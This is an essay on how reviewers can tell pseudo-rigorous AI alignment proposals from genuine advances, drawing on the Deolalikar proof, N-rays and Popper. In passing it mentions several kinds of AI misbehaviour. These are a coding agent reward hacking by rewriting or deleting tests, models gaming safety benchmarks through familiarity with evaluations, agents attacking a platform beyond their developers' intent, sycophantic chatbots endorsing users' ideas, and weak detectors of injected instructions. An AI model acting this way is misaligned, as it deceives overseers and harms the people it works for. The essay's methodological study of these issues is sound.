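# Telling pseudo-rigorous AI safety proposals from genuine advances

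## What a pseudo-rigorous proposal is, and what an advance in AI safety is

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of it deals with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Academics, companies and many amateurs publish proposals for solving all or part of this problem, and people such as journal referees, grant officers and forum moderators have to decide which ones deserve careful review.

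A pseudo-rigorous proposal looks like careful work, with new terms, equations, exact figures and perhaps a section headed "Validation", but its central claim is undefined, untestable or unsupported by its argument. Its conclusion may be true, but the proposal gives readers no reason to believe it. An advance is a result that lets other people do, predict, prove or rule out something about AI safety that they could not before. A clear negative result counts. Neither definition depends on who the author is.

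### Fraud, error and speculation

A pseudo-rigorous proposal makes a claim that its evidence, even taken at face value, is not enough to support. Its author may sincerely believe the claim, so calling the proposal pseudo-rigorous is not an accusation of lying. In a typical fraud, the claim is clear and testable, but the data behind it are fake. An integrity officer who checked the notebooks behind a pseudo-rigorous proposal would find nothing wrong. The American rules on federally funded health research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), honest error and differences of opinion fall outside that definition.

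Honest error is harder to distinguish from pseudo-rigour, since sincere people produce both. The difference is whether a critic can identify a specific mistake. If the fourth step of a proof is wrong, a reader can point to it, and the author can correct it or withdraw the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) makes much the same point with an example about fossils. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will listen when colleagues object, whereas a creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex* has evasions ready. A theory with such evasions built in is self-sealing, which means its supporters can count every outcome, including failure, in its favour.

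Pseudo-rigour differs somewhat from pseudoscience, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pseudoscience in common usage involves a sustained effort to promote a deviant doctrine, so a biochemist who does sloppy work on one topic after another, with no pet theory, is doing bad science instead. A pseudo-rigorous alignment proposal needs no doctrine behind it and can be a single short paper by someone with conventional opinions about AI risk.

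Early speculation isn't pseudo-rigorous if its author labels it as speculation. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the pseudonymous forum writer eggsyntax (2025) calls the exploration stage of research vital and asks only that people know which stage they are in. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) Someone who writes "this is half-formed and I don't know how to test it" isn't claiming rigor, but the same idea presented with a numbered theorem and figures to three decimal places may be pseudo-rigorous.

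### What a proposal contains, and what an advance looks like

A complete proposal has a threat model, a method, and an argument or some evidence that the method deals with the threat. The threat model states which system could fail, how, and under what conditions. Without it, "safer" has no definite meaning. For example, reducing the rate at which chatbots invent facts improves safety if the danger comes from incompetent systems. But *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that people who fear a highly competent system scheming against its overseers may object to the same improvement, because it makes the system more competent. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research with roughly $40 million in funding, told applicants that the funder might ask them to connect their projects to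 the threat models it had described.

A safety case, by the standard definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice comes from older industries, and Britain's nuclear industry has had safety cases since 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence into seven families, including experiments, expert judgement, formal methods and records from systems in use. Few alignment proposals come near a full safety case, but claim, argument and evidence are still the parts to look for. A pseudo-rigorous proposal often has all three, but the evidence doesn't support the argument or the argument doesn't establish the claim.

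Advances in AI safety seldom look like solutions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several results that show the range of such advances.

One advance is a theorem that Agarwal proved in 2026. It shows that for sufficiently general architectures, deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property over every input it could receive is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer correctly in all cases. For simpler feed-forward networks the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every case. These are worst-case results, so they rule out a universal alignment checker but leave room for checking restricted systems. Reviewers can also use them as a standing objection, a known difficulty that has defeated earlier proposals of the same kind and that any new one must answer.

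In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model against an imperfect proxy for what they want. As the model was optimised further against the proxy, its performance by the true standard first improved and then got worse. Anyone who plans to optimise a proxy can now expect this pattern and look for the point where performance starts to fall.

Even a very small counterexample can be useful. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues described systems that behave competently in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. A single clean case is enough to show that we can't infer from a system's good performance that it has the goal we intended.

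A measurement helps people judge how far to trust a tool they already use. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts about evaluation procedures and found that the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, so part of a good score may reflect familiarity with testing. A negative result gives researchers reason to set an approach aside, at least for a while. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found that classifiers meant to catch malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input did little better than chance when the attacker manipulated the context.

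Großmann assembles this material to argue that nobody will solve alignment once and for all, so the selection leans towards bad news. There are also constructive advances, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. Whatever its limits, it gave developers a new working technique. Later researchers can use all these results whether or not they share the author's outlook.

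### Why alignment is easy to imitate

Alignment is unusually vulnerable to bad imitations of good research, partly because its methods are unsettled. CeSIA's *AI Safety is Challenging*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers still disagree about the core problems and the main threat models. The British government's AI Security Institute invites work from many disciplines, and the topics in its *Our priority research areas* range from highly theoretical to highly empirical. This openness is sensible, but it means that reviewers cannot reject a proposal just because its method is strange, since some good work in the field also uses strange methods.

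Genuine AI safety papers also don't consistently meet a standard that an imitation would visibly fail. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for outside verification and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their limitations. The evidence is limited, with only ten papers and one coder, and on Navaie's own interval the true share of verified papers could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, a reviewer who rejected every paper without outside verification would probably reject most genuine work. A limitations section doesn't distinguish genuine work either, because anybody can write one.

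Many of the claims also concern systems that nobody has built. Open Philanthropy wanted techniques that would hold up far beyond human-level ability, and was not confident that any existing technique would. Navaie adds that an alignment researcher has to show that a system will not fail catastrophically, and cannot ethically test this by running the system until it fails. So an author who says "no test is possible yet" may be telling the truth. But that excuse is weaker than it used to be, because researchers now have real misbehaviour to test ideas against. Großmann cites an investigation of a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and continued after recognising that the attack was outside what their developers intended. A proposal that applies only to some future machine should therefore explain why.

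The deepest difficulty is that the field has no agreed formal statement of its problem, whereas even a wrong proof of Fermat's Last Theorem addresses an agreed statement. Jha and colleagues find that "AI alignment" refers to three different goals: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that it does not worsen bad trends in society, and that a very powerful system does not pursue ends that would lead it to take control. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual description, acting in accordance with human intentions or values, doesn't specify which values are meant or whose. An author can therefore develop a method first and then choose a definition of alignment that fits it.

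A proposal can be just as vague about when to judge whether a system is aligned. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of 2000, the system was aligned. If transformers later did great damage, a critic who judged by consequences could call it misaligned. If the choice between these standards is left until afterwards, no outcome can count against the proposal.

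### How LLMs made the form cheap

Polished technical prose used to be some evidence of effort. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how far this still holds, using 2.1 million preprints. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among manuscripts with no sign of LLM help, but with a worse chance among LLM-assisted ones. The data stop in June 2024, the researchers inferred LLM use from abstracts, and publication is only a rough measure of quality, but referees' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes how reviewers can now receive thin studies that read as confidently as real contributions.

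Papers were already coming to look more scientific before LLMs arrived. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in scientific writing continued unbroken through the arrival of chatbots. In computer science, the share of papers with a "Method" section rose from 11 to 45 per cent over the period. But with LLMs, someone with no training in the field can now produce the same look in an evening, equations included.

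Language models also tend to agree with their users or praise their work, which is called sycophancy. The signs of it that eggsyntax lists in supposed breakthroughs are that the chatbot confirms the discovery and may even tell the user that having doubts shows the idea is valid. But eggsyntax insists that a language model's involvement is not by itself a reason to dismiss an idea, which seems right.

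### An invented proposal

The following proposal is invented, but its traits are common. Its author introduces a "value coherence index", a number between 0 and 1 that is supposed to measure how consistent an AI model's values are, but gives no procedure for computing it. A model with a high index then operates behind three safety layers: a filter on incoming requests, a monitor on the model's reasoning, and a check on each action before it takes effect. The author puts the failure rate of each layer at 1 in 100, multiplies the three rates, and promises that the chance of a misaligned action is below one in a million. If a high-scoring model misbehaves, the author explains that its coherence was still "settling" and that the theory predicts this. In the "Validation" section, the author reports that the chatbot that helped draft the paper has examined the framework and confirmed it.

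Four features of this proposal are suspect. It uses a coined term without defining it, so two readers could not measure the same model and compare their answers. It is also unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count as showing it false, because the "settling" clause discounts the only one that could. The one-in-a-million figure is precise but rests on unstated assumptions, chiefly that the three layers fail independently. Finally, the validation is self-referential, meaning that the evidence comes only from the proposal's author, from a measure the proposal itself defines, or from an AI system that helped to write it.

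None of these features is enough on its own to show whether a proposal is pseudo-rigorous. "Goal misgeneralisation", for example, was once a newly coined term. A reviewer who rejects every proposal with a new term or a bold number will turn away some good ones (false rejections), and a reviewer who ignores these features will accept some worthless ones (false acceptances). The expected number of each error depends on the base rate, which is the share of good proposals among all submissions, before any screening.

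Reviewers and researchers hold at least five views on how to screen proposals better. Some think a practised reader can usually spot a bad proposal from its vocabulary, its figures and the way it makes claims. Others would ignore the style and require the author to say in advance what result would prove the proposal wrong. People with a background in security tend to trust neither the writing nor a test the author has chosen, and want experts to attack the proposal and see whether it survives. A stricter group accepts only a machine-checked proof, which is written in a formal language and verified at every step by a computer program. Such a proof still leaves a specification gap, the difference between the formal statement and the real-world property people care about. Finally, some critics think screening already does too much harm, because it may throw out an odd, badly presented idea that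 the field needed.

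## The view that the text itself gives a bad proposal away

Suppose a forum or a small grant programme receives 300 alignment proposals in a year, and carefully reviewing each one takes two days. Reviewing them all would take 600 working days, so nobody will do it. Spending ten minutes on each would take 50 hours, which is possible. Some people think a practised reader can spot many of the bad proposals that quickly, because they have recognisable marks.

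In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. If he was too strict, he might be remembered for turning away a self-taught genius, but if he was too lenient, he would spend his life checking cranks' papers. Putting off the decision didn't help, because leaving a paper unread in effect rejects it.

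Any shortcut of this kind depends on bad submissions being alike, and they do seem to be. NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) introduced an early version of a well-known checklist with the remark that many of the theories on computer bulletin boards were "surprisingly similar in style". Authors also repeat each other's mistakes. A commenter on Aaronson's post, signing as Luca, found most supposed proofs that P is not equal to NP (a famous conjecture, explained below) easy to review. After the bizarre notation, the author always assumed that a computer must rule out an enormous number of possible solutions one by one, which is what the proof needed to show.

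### Signs of form and signs of content

A reader can see signs of form, such as typesetting, tone or vocabulary, without following the argument. Signs of content concern what the author claims and whether anything supports it. Most published lists mix the two.

*A Measure for Crackpots* (Gruenberger, 1962), a paper from the American research institute RAND, lists thirteen items for telling a scientist's work from a crank's. Some concern the work, including public verifiability, predictability, controlled experiments and fruitfulness. Others concern the author's manner, such as humility, paranoia, a "dollar complex" and the "Fulton non sequitur", the argument that people laughed at the steamboat pioneer Robert Fulton too. Gruenberger tried the list on recognised scientists, discredited cranks, and advocates of extrasensory perception, whose case he considered open.

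The mathematical physicist John Baez turned the idea into a half-joking score in *The Crackpot Index*. A theory starts with a credit of minus 5 points. It then gets 5 points for each word in capital letters, 5 for each mention of "Einstien", 10 for a claim to be at the cutting edge of a paradigm shift and 40 for a comparison with Galileo. Baez also scored content. A vacuous statement adds 2 points, a logically inconsistent one adds 3, and each new term used without a proper definition adds 10. A revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions gets 50, the most for any item. By my reckoning, the invented proposal with the "value coherence index" would score 65, because it has two undefined terms (the index itself and "settling") and no testable prediction. It would get no points for capitals, Einstein or Galileo.

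In *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* (2007), the physicist Sean Carroll asked almost entirely about content. He told would-be revolutionaries to learn the field, confront the fundamental objections to their claims, and present the discovery completely enough for a stranger to make predictions with it. His example for the second demand shows how quick such a check can be. Someone announces a theory that removes the need for dark matter but appears to conflict with well-understood mathematics. A working cosmologist glances through the introduction for a paragraph explaining why the usual result doesn't apply, and stops reading if there isn't one.

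Three of Aaronson's ten signs are signs of form. The authors don't use TeX, the typesetting system of most mathematicians; they spend pages on standard material; or they wax poetic about philosophical implications. The other seven concern content:

- The authors don't understand the question.
- Their approach would yield something much stronger than they claim, perhaps something false.
- It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention.
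- A firm claim in the abstract has turned into "seems to work" by the end.
- There are technicalities but no new idea.
- The paper doesn't build on any earlier work.
- The techniques seem too weak for the problem.

Aaronson called the last test the slipperiest, but also the decisive one in many cases. He compared it to being blindfolded in Boston, driven around for twenty minutes, and told you are in Beijing. You may see pagoda roofs, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown. He deliberately left the author's identity off the list because he saw a danger of elitism. He also warned that a paper can fail some of the tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong.

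*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, from September 2025, lists warning signs for authors to look for in their own work. Most concern the form of the idea and the circumstances in which it was developed. The signs include having no peer-reviewed publications in the area and having worked the idea out in a long conversation with a chatbot. The idea often combines several fields, introduces new terminology, and uses words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence". eggsyntax treats a match as a reason for authors to check their work, first by asking a fresh chatbot and then by experiment, not as a verdict on the idea.

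### What language models did to the signs of form

In 2008 Aaronson estimated that the TeX test, which flags papers not written in TeX, caught at least 60 per cent of wrong breakthroughs, though he knew of a few distinguished exceptions. The test presumably worked because people picked up TeX while learning to do mathematics, which most cranks had not done. Today eggsyntax lists formatting LaTeX, the common version of TeX, among the routine jobs that scientists give to LLMs, and amateurs can do the same. Baez's crackpot index gives 10 points to authors who say they only need "someone to express it in terms of equations", which a chatbot will now do for anyone who asks.

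A language model will correct the spelling of Einstein, remove the mention of Galileo and cut the philosophical ending. Telltale keywords will help identify bad proposals only until authors hear about them. Polished writing may now even count slightly against a paper, given what Kusumegi and colleagues found about complex writing.

Signs in a proposal's content have remained more reliable, because an author can't properly remove them without fixing the argument. Better prose doesn't fix a method that contradicts a theorem, for example. But LLMs have made even these signs slower to check. Aaronson and Carroll could often stop when a proposal didn't mention the known difficulty. Now a chatbot can write a confident-sounding paragraph about any difficulty, so the reviewer has to read it and decide whether it answers the problem.

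Aaronson wrote for mathematicians, but several of his signs about content carry over to alignment. One is that an argument proves too much, as it does in the invented proposal with three safety layers. If the three different layers were replaced with three copies of the same filter, the author's multiplication would still give one in a million. That result would be false, because identical filters miss the same requests. A tool that is supposed to check any AI system for alignment conflicts with Agarwal's undecidability theorem, so its author has to say which systems or properties it gives up on. A plan to control superhuman systems by wording their instructions carefully relies on a technique too weak for the problem.

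### Deolalikar's proof that P is not equal to NP

A public case in August 2010 tested how much experts can tell from a text. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a precise technical sense, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* illustrates the difference with mislaid keys, which are hard to find but easy to recognise. Almost all computer scientists believed that P and NP were different, but nobody had proved it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute was offering a million dollars for an answer.

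Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs with a doctorate in mathematics, sent a few experts a draft proof that P is not equal to NP, and it leaked on 7 August (Lipton and Regan, 2013, *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd*). The paper made a good first impression. Stephen Cook, who first formulated the problem, called it a relatively serious claim. Lipton (2010), in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP*, found it long and well written at first glance, and noted that it cited two of the known barriers to any such proof. Aaronson, in *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, agreed that it was well written and competent on the background. But he had strong doubts, and without studying the paper in detail he offered to add $200,000 of his own to the Clay Millennium Prize if Deolalikar won it.

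Within a week, Aaronson set out his reasons in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*. The paper lacked the usual structure of lemmas, theorems and proofs, a structure that makes errors easier to find. It proved no weaker results on the way to P≠NP. He had read the overview several times and couldn't see how the proof was meant to work. Above all, anyone claiming such a proof should be able to explain at once why the argument fails for certain problems that closely resemble the hard ones but that computers can solve quickly. Aaronson was fairly sure that this question alone was enough to refute every attempt he had seen.

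The logician Alasdair Urquhart had read the paper through by 11 August (*P NP buzz*, 2010). He wrote that about three quarters of it was general remarks or known material, and that this part was fine. In the section that was supposed to contain the proof, he found a key notion described in a rambling way with a coloured diagram, and a crucial proposition with no proof.

Deolalikar's argument concerned satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition on a list. He translated fast computation into formal logic, argued that this logic could only produce solutions with a fairly simple structure, and pointed out that the solutions of random satisfiability problems have a very rich structure. Kenneth Regan had some background in all the fields involved, and about forty minutes into reading he suspected a gap in the translation. *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's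 Proof* (Lipton, 2010), published on 12 August, included a letter from Neil Immerman, who had co-discovered the theorem the translation relied on. Immerman explained that Deolalikar had restricted the logic in two ways, and that the restricted version can't express everything in P. So the argument could at best show that some weaker kind of computation fails to solve satisfiability.

Other readers attacked the claim about solutions. In a variant called XOR-SAT, the conditions are linear equations, which a computer solves quickly, yet the solutions can have the same rich structure. An argument from structure alone would therefore wrongly imply that XOR-SAT is hard. The physicist and computer scientist Cristopher Moore had raised this objection within hours of Lipton's first post. Lipton and Regan (2010) gathered the objections on 15 August in *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old*. A commenter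 there compared the paper to a blueprint for a revolutionary car which also implied that the car would run just as well on tap water.

The mathematician Terence Tao traced the deepest error to a term Deolalikar had coined, "polylog parameterizable". It meant roughly that a small number of parameters is enough to describe a collection of solutions, but Deolalikar never defined it exactly. In one half of the proof it had to mean that the collection itself has such a short description, while in the other it could only mean that the collection is a projection, a kind of shadow, of a larger one that does. A projection can be more complicated than the collection it comes from, so the two halves were about different properties. One commenter wrote that a precise definition would have exposed the problem much sooner, probably to Deolalikar himself before he shared the draft.

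This case partly supports the idea that the text gives a bad proposal away. Aaronson's offer proves little, since anyone who bet against every claimed proof of P≠NP would have had an excellent record up to then. His list of signs appeared after the main flaws were known. But he had also guessed, from the paper's heavy use of one branch of logic, that Deolalikar had misapplied a theorem from that branch. He reported that the guess was correct, with some embarrassment at how little understanding had gone into it. Regan's early suspicion is even better evidence, because he posted it the same evening. In both cases the useful signs were in the paper's content, and it took an expert to see them. A reader who knew only what good mathematics looks like would probably have accepted the paper.

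Confirming the suspicions took a lot of work. Science News counted about a dozen top researchers who dropped their other projects for a week, and over 1,000 comments. Aaronson doubted that the field could do this several times a year. Tao disagreed about the burden, arguing that one public discussion had saved many experts from each doing the same groundwork in private, and that the field's "spam filter" for such proofs was now better. Deolalikar never retracted the claim. According to Lipton and Regan, by 2013 his revised paper had grown to 200 pages with, as far as they could tell, little new content, and he had not released it.

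The paper had two kinds of flaw that a reviewer needs to tell apart. Its misuse of Immerman's theorem was an ordinary error, which an expert could point to and explain in two pages. The part that depended on "polylog parameterizable" was pseudo-rigorous, because its claims were too vague to be wrong until the critics supplied definitions.

### Coined terms and the substitution test

A good definition of a new term can be a major contribution. Lipton (2013), in *Psst Its the Definition*, gives Lebesgue's measure and Turing's machines as examples, and doubts that modern analysis or complexity theory would look the same without them. But an author can also use a new term in place of an argument, and readers may not notice. Some experiments suggest that jargon impresses readers, which would make the substitution harder to spot.

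A reviewer can check for this with a substitution test. The reviewer replaces each coined term in the main claim with the author's definition. If a definition contains another coined term, the reviewer replaces that too, until only ordinary words and standard technical terms are left. The reviewer then checks whether the sentence still makes a claim.

The main claim of the invented proposal is that a model with a high value coherence index is safe to run behind three layers of checks. The author describes the index only as a number that measures how consistent a model's values are. With that description in place of the term, the claim is that a model with very consistent values, by an unspecified measure, is safe to run behind three layers of checks. Nobody can tell which models this covers. Consistency is also the wrong thing to want on its own, since a model could pursue a harmful goal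 with perfect consistency, and this is easier to notice once the pleasant word "coherence" is gone.

The author might respond with a real definition, in which the index is the share of 500 moral dilemmas, each put to the model in two wordings, that the model answers the same way both times. The claim then becomes that a model which scores, say, 95 per cent is safe behind the three layers. Two reviewers could now measure the same model and compare their results, but they would soon notice that a model which refuses every question gets a perfect score. The proposal is now a modest hypothesis about rewording, which could be worth an experiment but is far from a theory of safe AI.

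A different definition might make things worse. If the author defines the index as how far a model's values prevent misaligned behaviour, the claim becomes that models whose values prevent misaligned behaviour don't misbehave. This is true of any model, so a developer learns nothing from it.

"Reward hacking" does much better. It means getting a high score on the training measure without doing what the developers wanted. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded when the tests pass might rewrite the tests. If we substitute the definition into "Locking the test files reduces reward hacking", the sentence becomes "Locking the test files makes the agent less likely to get a high score without doing the task". This is the same claim, and an experimenter knows what to count. People will argue over borderline cases in which nobody is sure what the developers wanted, but they won't argue much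 over clear cases, such as an agent that deleted the tests.

I think a new term is justified if a stranger could apply its definition, the main claim still holds when the definition replaces the term, and no existing term already has that meaning. The last condition matters because some authors define a term well but only rename something familiar. Deolalikar's critics had good reason to coin "pp" and "ppp" for two properties he had conflated in his proof. They could give explicit cases that had one property but not the other, and one commenter had a half-page proof that the two differ. Without these terms, the error would have been hard to state.

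Passing the test is only a first step, because a clear claim can still be false. An idea that its author has labelled as speculation can fail the test without that counting against it.

### Alignment research has plenty of jargon too

An outsider might reasonably object that established alignment researchers coin terms too, so they shouldn't criticise others for it. They write about corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down) and mesa-optimisers (trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach some goal), and a newcomer can hardly tell these words from a crank's inventions. Some of the suspicious keywords on eggsyntax's list are also common in respectable work. AI researchers discuss recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), and many of the people who found the flaws in Deolalikar's proof work in a field called complexity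 theory.

This objection is a good reason not to trust a count of strange words or a keyword filter. It is weaker against the substitution test. An author who uses "corrigibility" can cite a published definition, which the reader can put into the sentence, but an author who introduces a new term has to define it in the paper.

But some established terms also fail the test, including "alignment". Jha and colleagues found that the word is used for three different goals, so "our method improves alignment" isn't a definite claim until the author says which one is meant. Reviewers in the field are likely to fill in a meaning for a familiar word without noticing, and to penalise an outsider for an unfamiliar word that is no vaguer. To be fair, they should substitute definitions for every important term in the main claim, including terms they use themselves. Some respected papers would then be judged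 less favourably, probably rightly.

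## The view that a proposal must say what would prove it wrong

Some reviewers ask an author to name, before anyone runs a test, a result that would show the proposal's central claim to be wrong, and they stop reading if the author can't. They pay little attention to how the proposal is worded, because an author can define every term in a claim and still leave no way to find out that it is false.

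The demand goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he recalled how in Vienna in 1919 he began to wonder what was wrong with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. It troubled him that their theories fitted every case. He wasn't asking whether the theories were true, since he knew that science often errs and that pseudoscience may happen to be right. He once told Adler about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed this experience now included one more case.

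Popper also imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation. An Adlerian can explain both by feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. A theory that explains both acts equally well gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, though admirers saw its ability to explain both as a strength.

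Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, by an amount that astronomers could calculate and check with photographs taken during an eclipse. If the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been wrong. The size of the shift mattered too, because older physics could account for about half of it. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, and that a theory is better the more it rules out.

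This rule suits a busy reviewer. It applies equally to professors and amateurs, and it leaves the first piece of work, naming a test, to the author. It is also harder to satisfy with good prose alone, because a proposal that names a real test could fail it however well it is written.

Good scientists, however, often keep a theory after a prediction fails. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) pointed out that when Newton published his theory, people already knew that it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the theory of gravity and checks whether the atmosphere has bent the light, or proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one. Lakatos called the central laws the "hard core" of a research programme and the adjustable assumptions around them its "protective belt".

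Lakatos amended this view. He judged a programme over time, by whether its changes predicted anything new. An astronomer who proposes an unseen planet also calculates where it should be, so others can look. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in Russia, they explained why, but in his view they were only accounting for the facts afterwards. He also thought that new programmes deserve leniency, because some take decades to produce a successful prediction. Judging over time is not much help with an author's first proposal, but by the fourth version a reviewer can ask what each change since the first has predicted.

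### The N-ray affair

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. X-rays had been discovered only eight years earlier, so another discovery seemed plausible. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Blondlot first detected the rays by slight changes in the brightness of a small electric spark. Later he used phosphorescent screens that supposedly glowed a little more when the rays fell on them. Within months many other scientists, most of them French, said they had seen the rays too. They reported that N-rays passed through metal but not through water, came from rabbits, frogs and the human brain, and could be stored in a brick.

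Many physicists saw nothing. Believers answered that these physicists' eyes weren't sensitive enough. Robert Wood of Johns Hopkins University, a specialist in optics who had also seen nothing, went to France in the summer of 1904 to watch the experiments. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints the letter Wood then sent to *Nature*.

Wood's hosts began with the spark, whose brightness was supposed to change when a hand blocked the rays. Wood could see no change, and they blamed his eyes. So he offered to move his own hand in and out of the path while they watched the screen and called out when he did it. They never gave a correct answer, and they reported changes while his hand was still.

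They next showed Wood an aluminium prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenter used a thin line of phosphorescent paint to locate the bright places in this spectrum to within a tenth of a millimetre. The slit that let the rays through was 2 or 3 millimetres wide, and Wood asked how so wide a beam could show such fine detail. They told him this was one of the rays' astonishing properties. Wood took the prism away in the dark, and the experimenter went on finding the bright places where they had been before.

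Wood then asked his hosts to judge from the screen which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. In the last demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes supposedly made a dim clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced it with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the observer still saw the improvement.

The believers' most objective evidence was a set of photographs of the spark with and without the rays. Wood noticed that the spark's brightness varied by about 25 per cent anyway. The experimenter also shifted the plate by hand every five seconds, knowing which image was which, and could have unintentionally favoured one. Wood proposed a better experiment that would take a day. Someone would prepare two sealed screens, identical except that one contained wet paper, which should block the rays, and the other dry paper. One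 person would change the screens and keep a record, while another, who didn't know which was in place, took a dozen or more photographs.

*Nature* printed the letter on 29 September 1904, and within months almost nobody believed in N-rays. Blondlot kept working on them for years.

The claim that N-rays existed was falsifiable in Popper's sense. If a prism produces the spectrum, the spectrum should disappear when the prism is removed, but Wood found that observers still reported seeing it. People had believed in N-rays for more than a year because they had a ready reason to ignore anyone who saw nothing. A reviewer therefore needs to look at how an author handles bad results as well as the claim itself.

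The chemist Irving Langmuir used N-rays as an example in a 1953 talk, later printed as Langmuir and Hall's *Pathological Science* (1989). He used the term "pathological science" for cases in which honest researchers fool themselves. He listed six symptoms, and we can compare the N-ray affair with them using his account and Wood's letter.

| Langmuir's symptom | N-rays |
|---|---|
| A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause adds nothing | Ten bricks storing N-rays had no more effect than one |
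| The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or needs very many measurements | Observers in dark rooms judged tiny changes in a faint glow |
| Researchers claim great accuracy | They located the rays to a tenth of a millimetre |
| The theory is fantastic and contrary to experience | A wide beam supposedly showed much finer detail |
| Researchers meet criticism with excuses made up on the spot | Critics had poor eyes, and the experimenters were tired |
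| Support rises to about half, then gradually fades away | About half of the papers were favourable at one time, but belief collapsed quickly |

The match is close except for the speed of the collapse, but Langmuir drew the list partly from the N-ray case, so the match is weak evidence that the list works elsewhere. Another of his cases complicates the lesson about blind tests. One blind success is encouraging, but other people need to be able to repeat it. Fred Allison claimed to identify chemicals by a tiny delay in the way a solution responds to a magnetic field. In Langmuir's telling, colleagues once gave Allison twenty or thirty secretly labelled solutions and he identified all of them. Langmuir still thought the effect was an illusion, and a chemist who had used the method to detect a new form of hydrogen told Langmuir that he could never repeat the result.

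Langmuir's first symptom can be applied to alignment proposals. If a training method makes models more honest, more of it should usually help more, at least up to a point, and the author should be able to say roughly where that point is.

### How a theory absorbs failure

The invented proposal with the value coherence index cannot be proved wrong because its author decides whether a model has "settled" only after seeing how it behaves.

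A deadline would fix this. Suppose the author writes that settling takes at most 10,000 training steps, and that after this a model scoring above 0.9 will break its instructions in fewer than 5 of 1,000 tasks. Even if nobody has tested this claim, it is not self-sealing, because violations in 60 tasks would count against it. A reviewer can tell an untested claim from a self-sealing one by describing two opposite results to the author before any experiment and asking what each would mean. If the author says both would support the theory, then the claim is self-sealing and neither result is evidence for it.

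Supporters of some theories can dismiss a reported failure by discrediting the person who reports it. Popper noticed that followers of Freud could blame a critic's disbelief on repression, and followers of Marx could blame it on class interest. Believers in N-rays blamed their critics' eyesight. An author can dismiss criticism in the same way if a chatbot treats doubts as a sign that the idea is valid. Language models tested on PseudoBench, a collection of pseudoscientific claims, amplified the hard-to-refute claims most.

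An excuse for a failed test can still be true, since people do get tired in dark rooms. If fatigue was the cause, the experimenters should have done better after a rest, so someone could have given them a break and repeated the prism trials. Lakatos approved of this sort of change, in which the excuse leads to a new prediction.

Even the claim that a system is misaligned becomes impossible to disprove if people decide what the system was meant to do only after seeing the harm. Großmann recommends deciding this beforehand, much as negligence law judges an action by what could have been known at the time.

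### Claims about systems that nobody has built

Some researchers argue that by the time anyone can observe how a superintelligent system behaves, it may be too late to act on what they learn. It seems a strict follower of Popper would then have to reject the most important part of the field.

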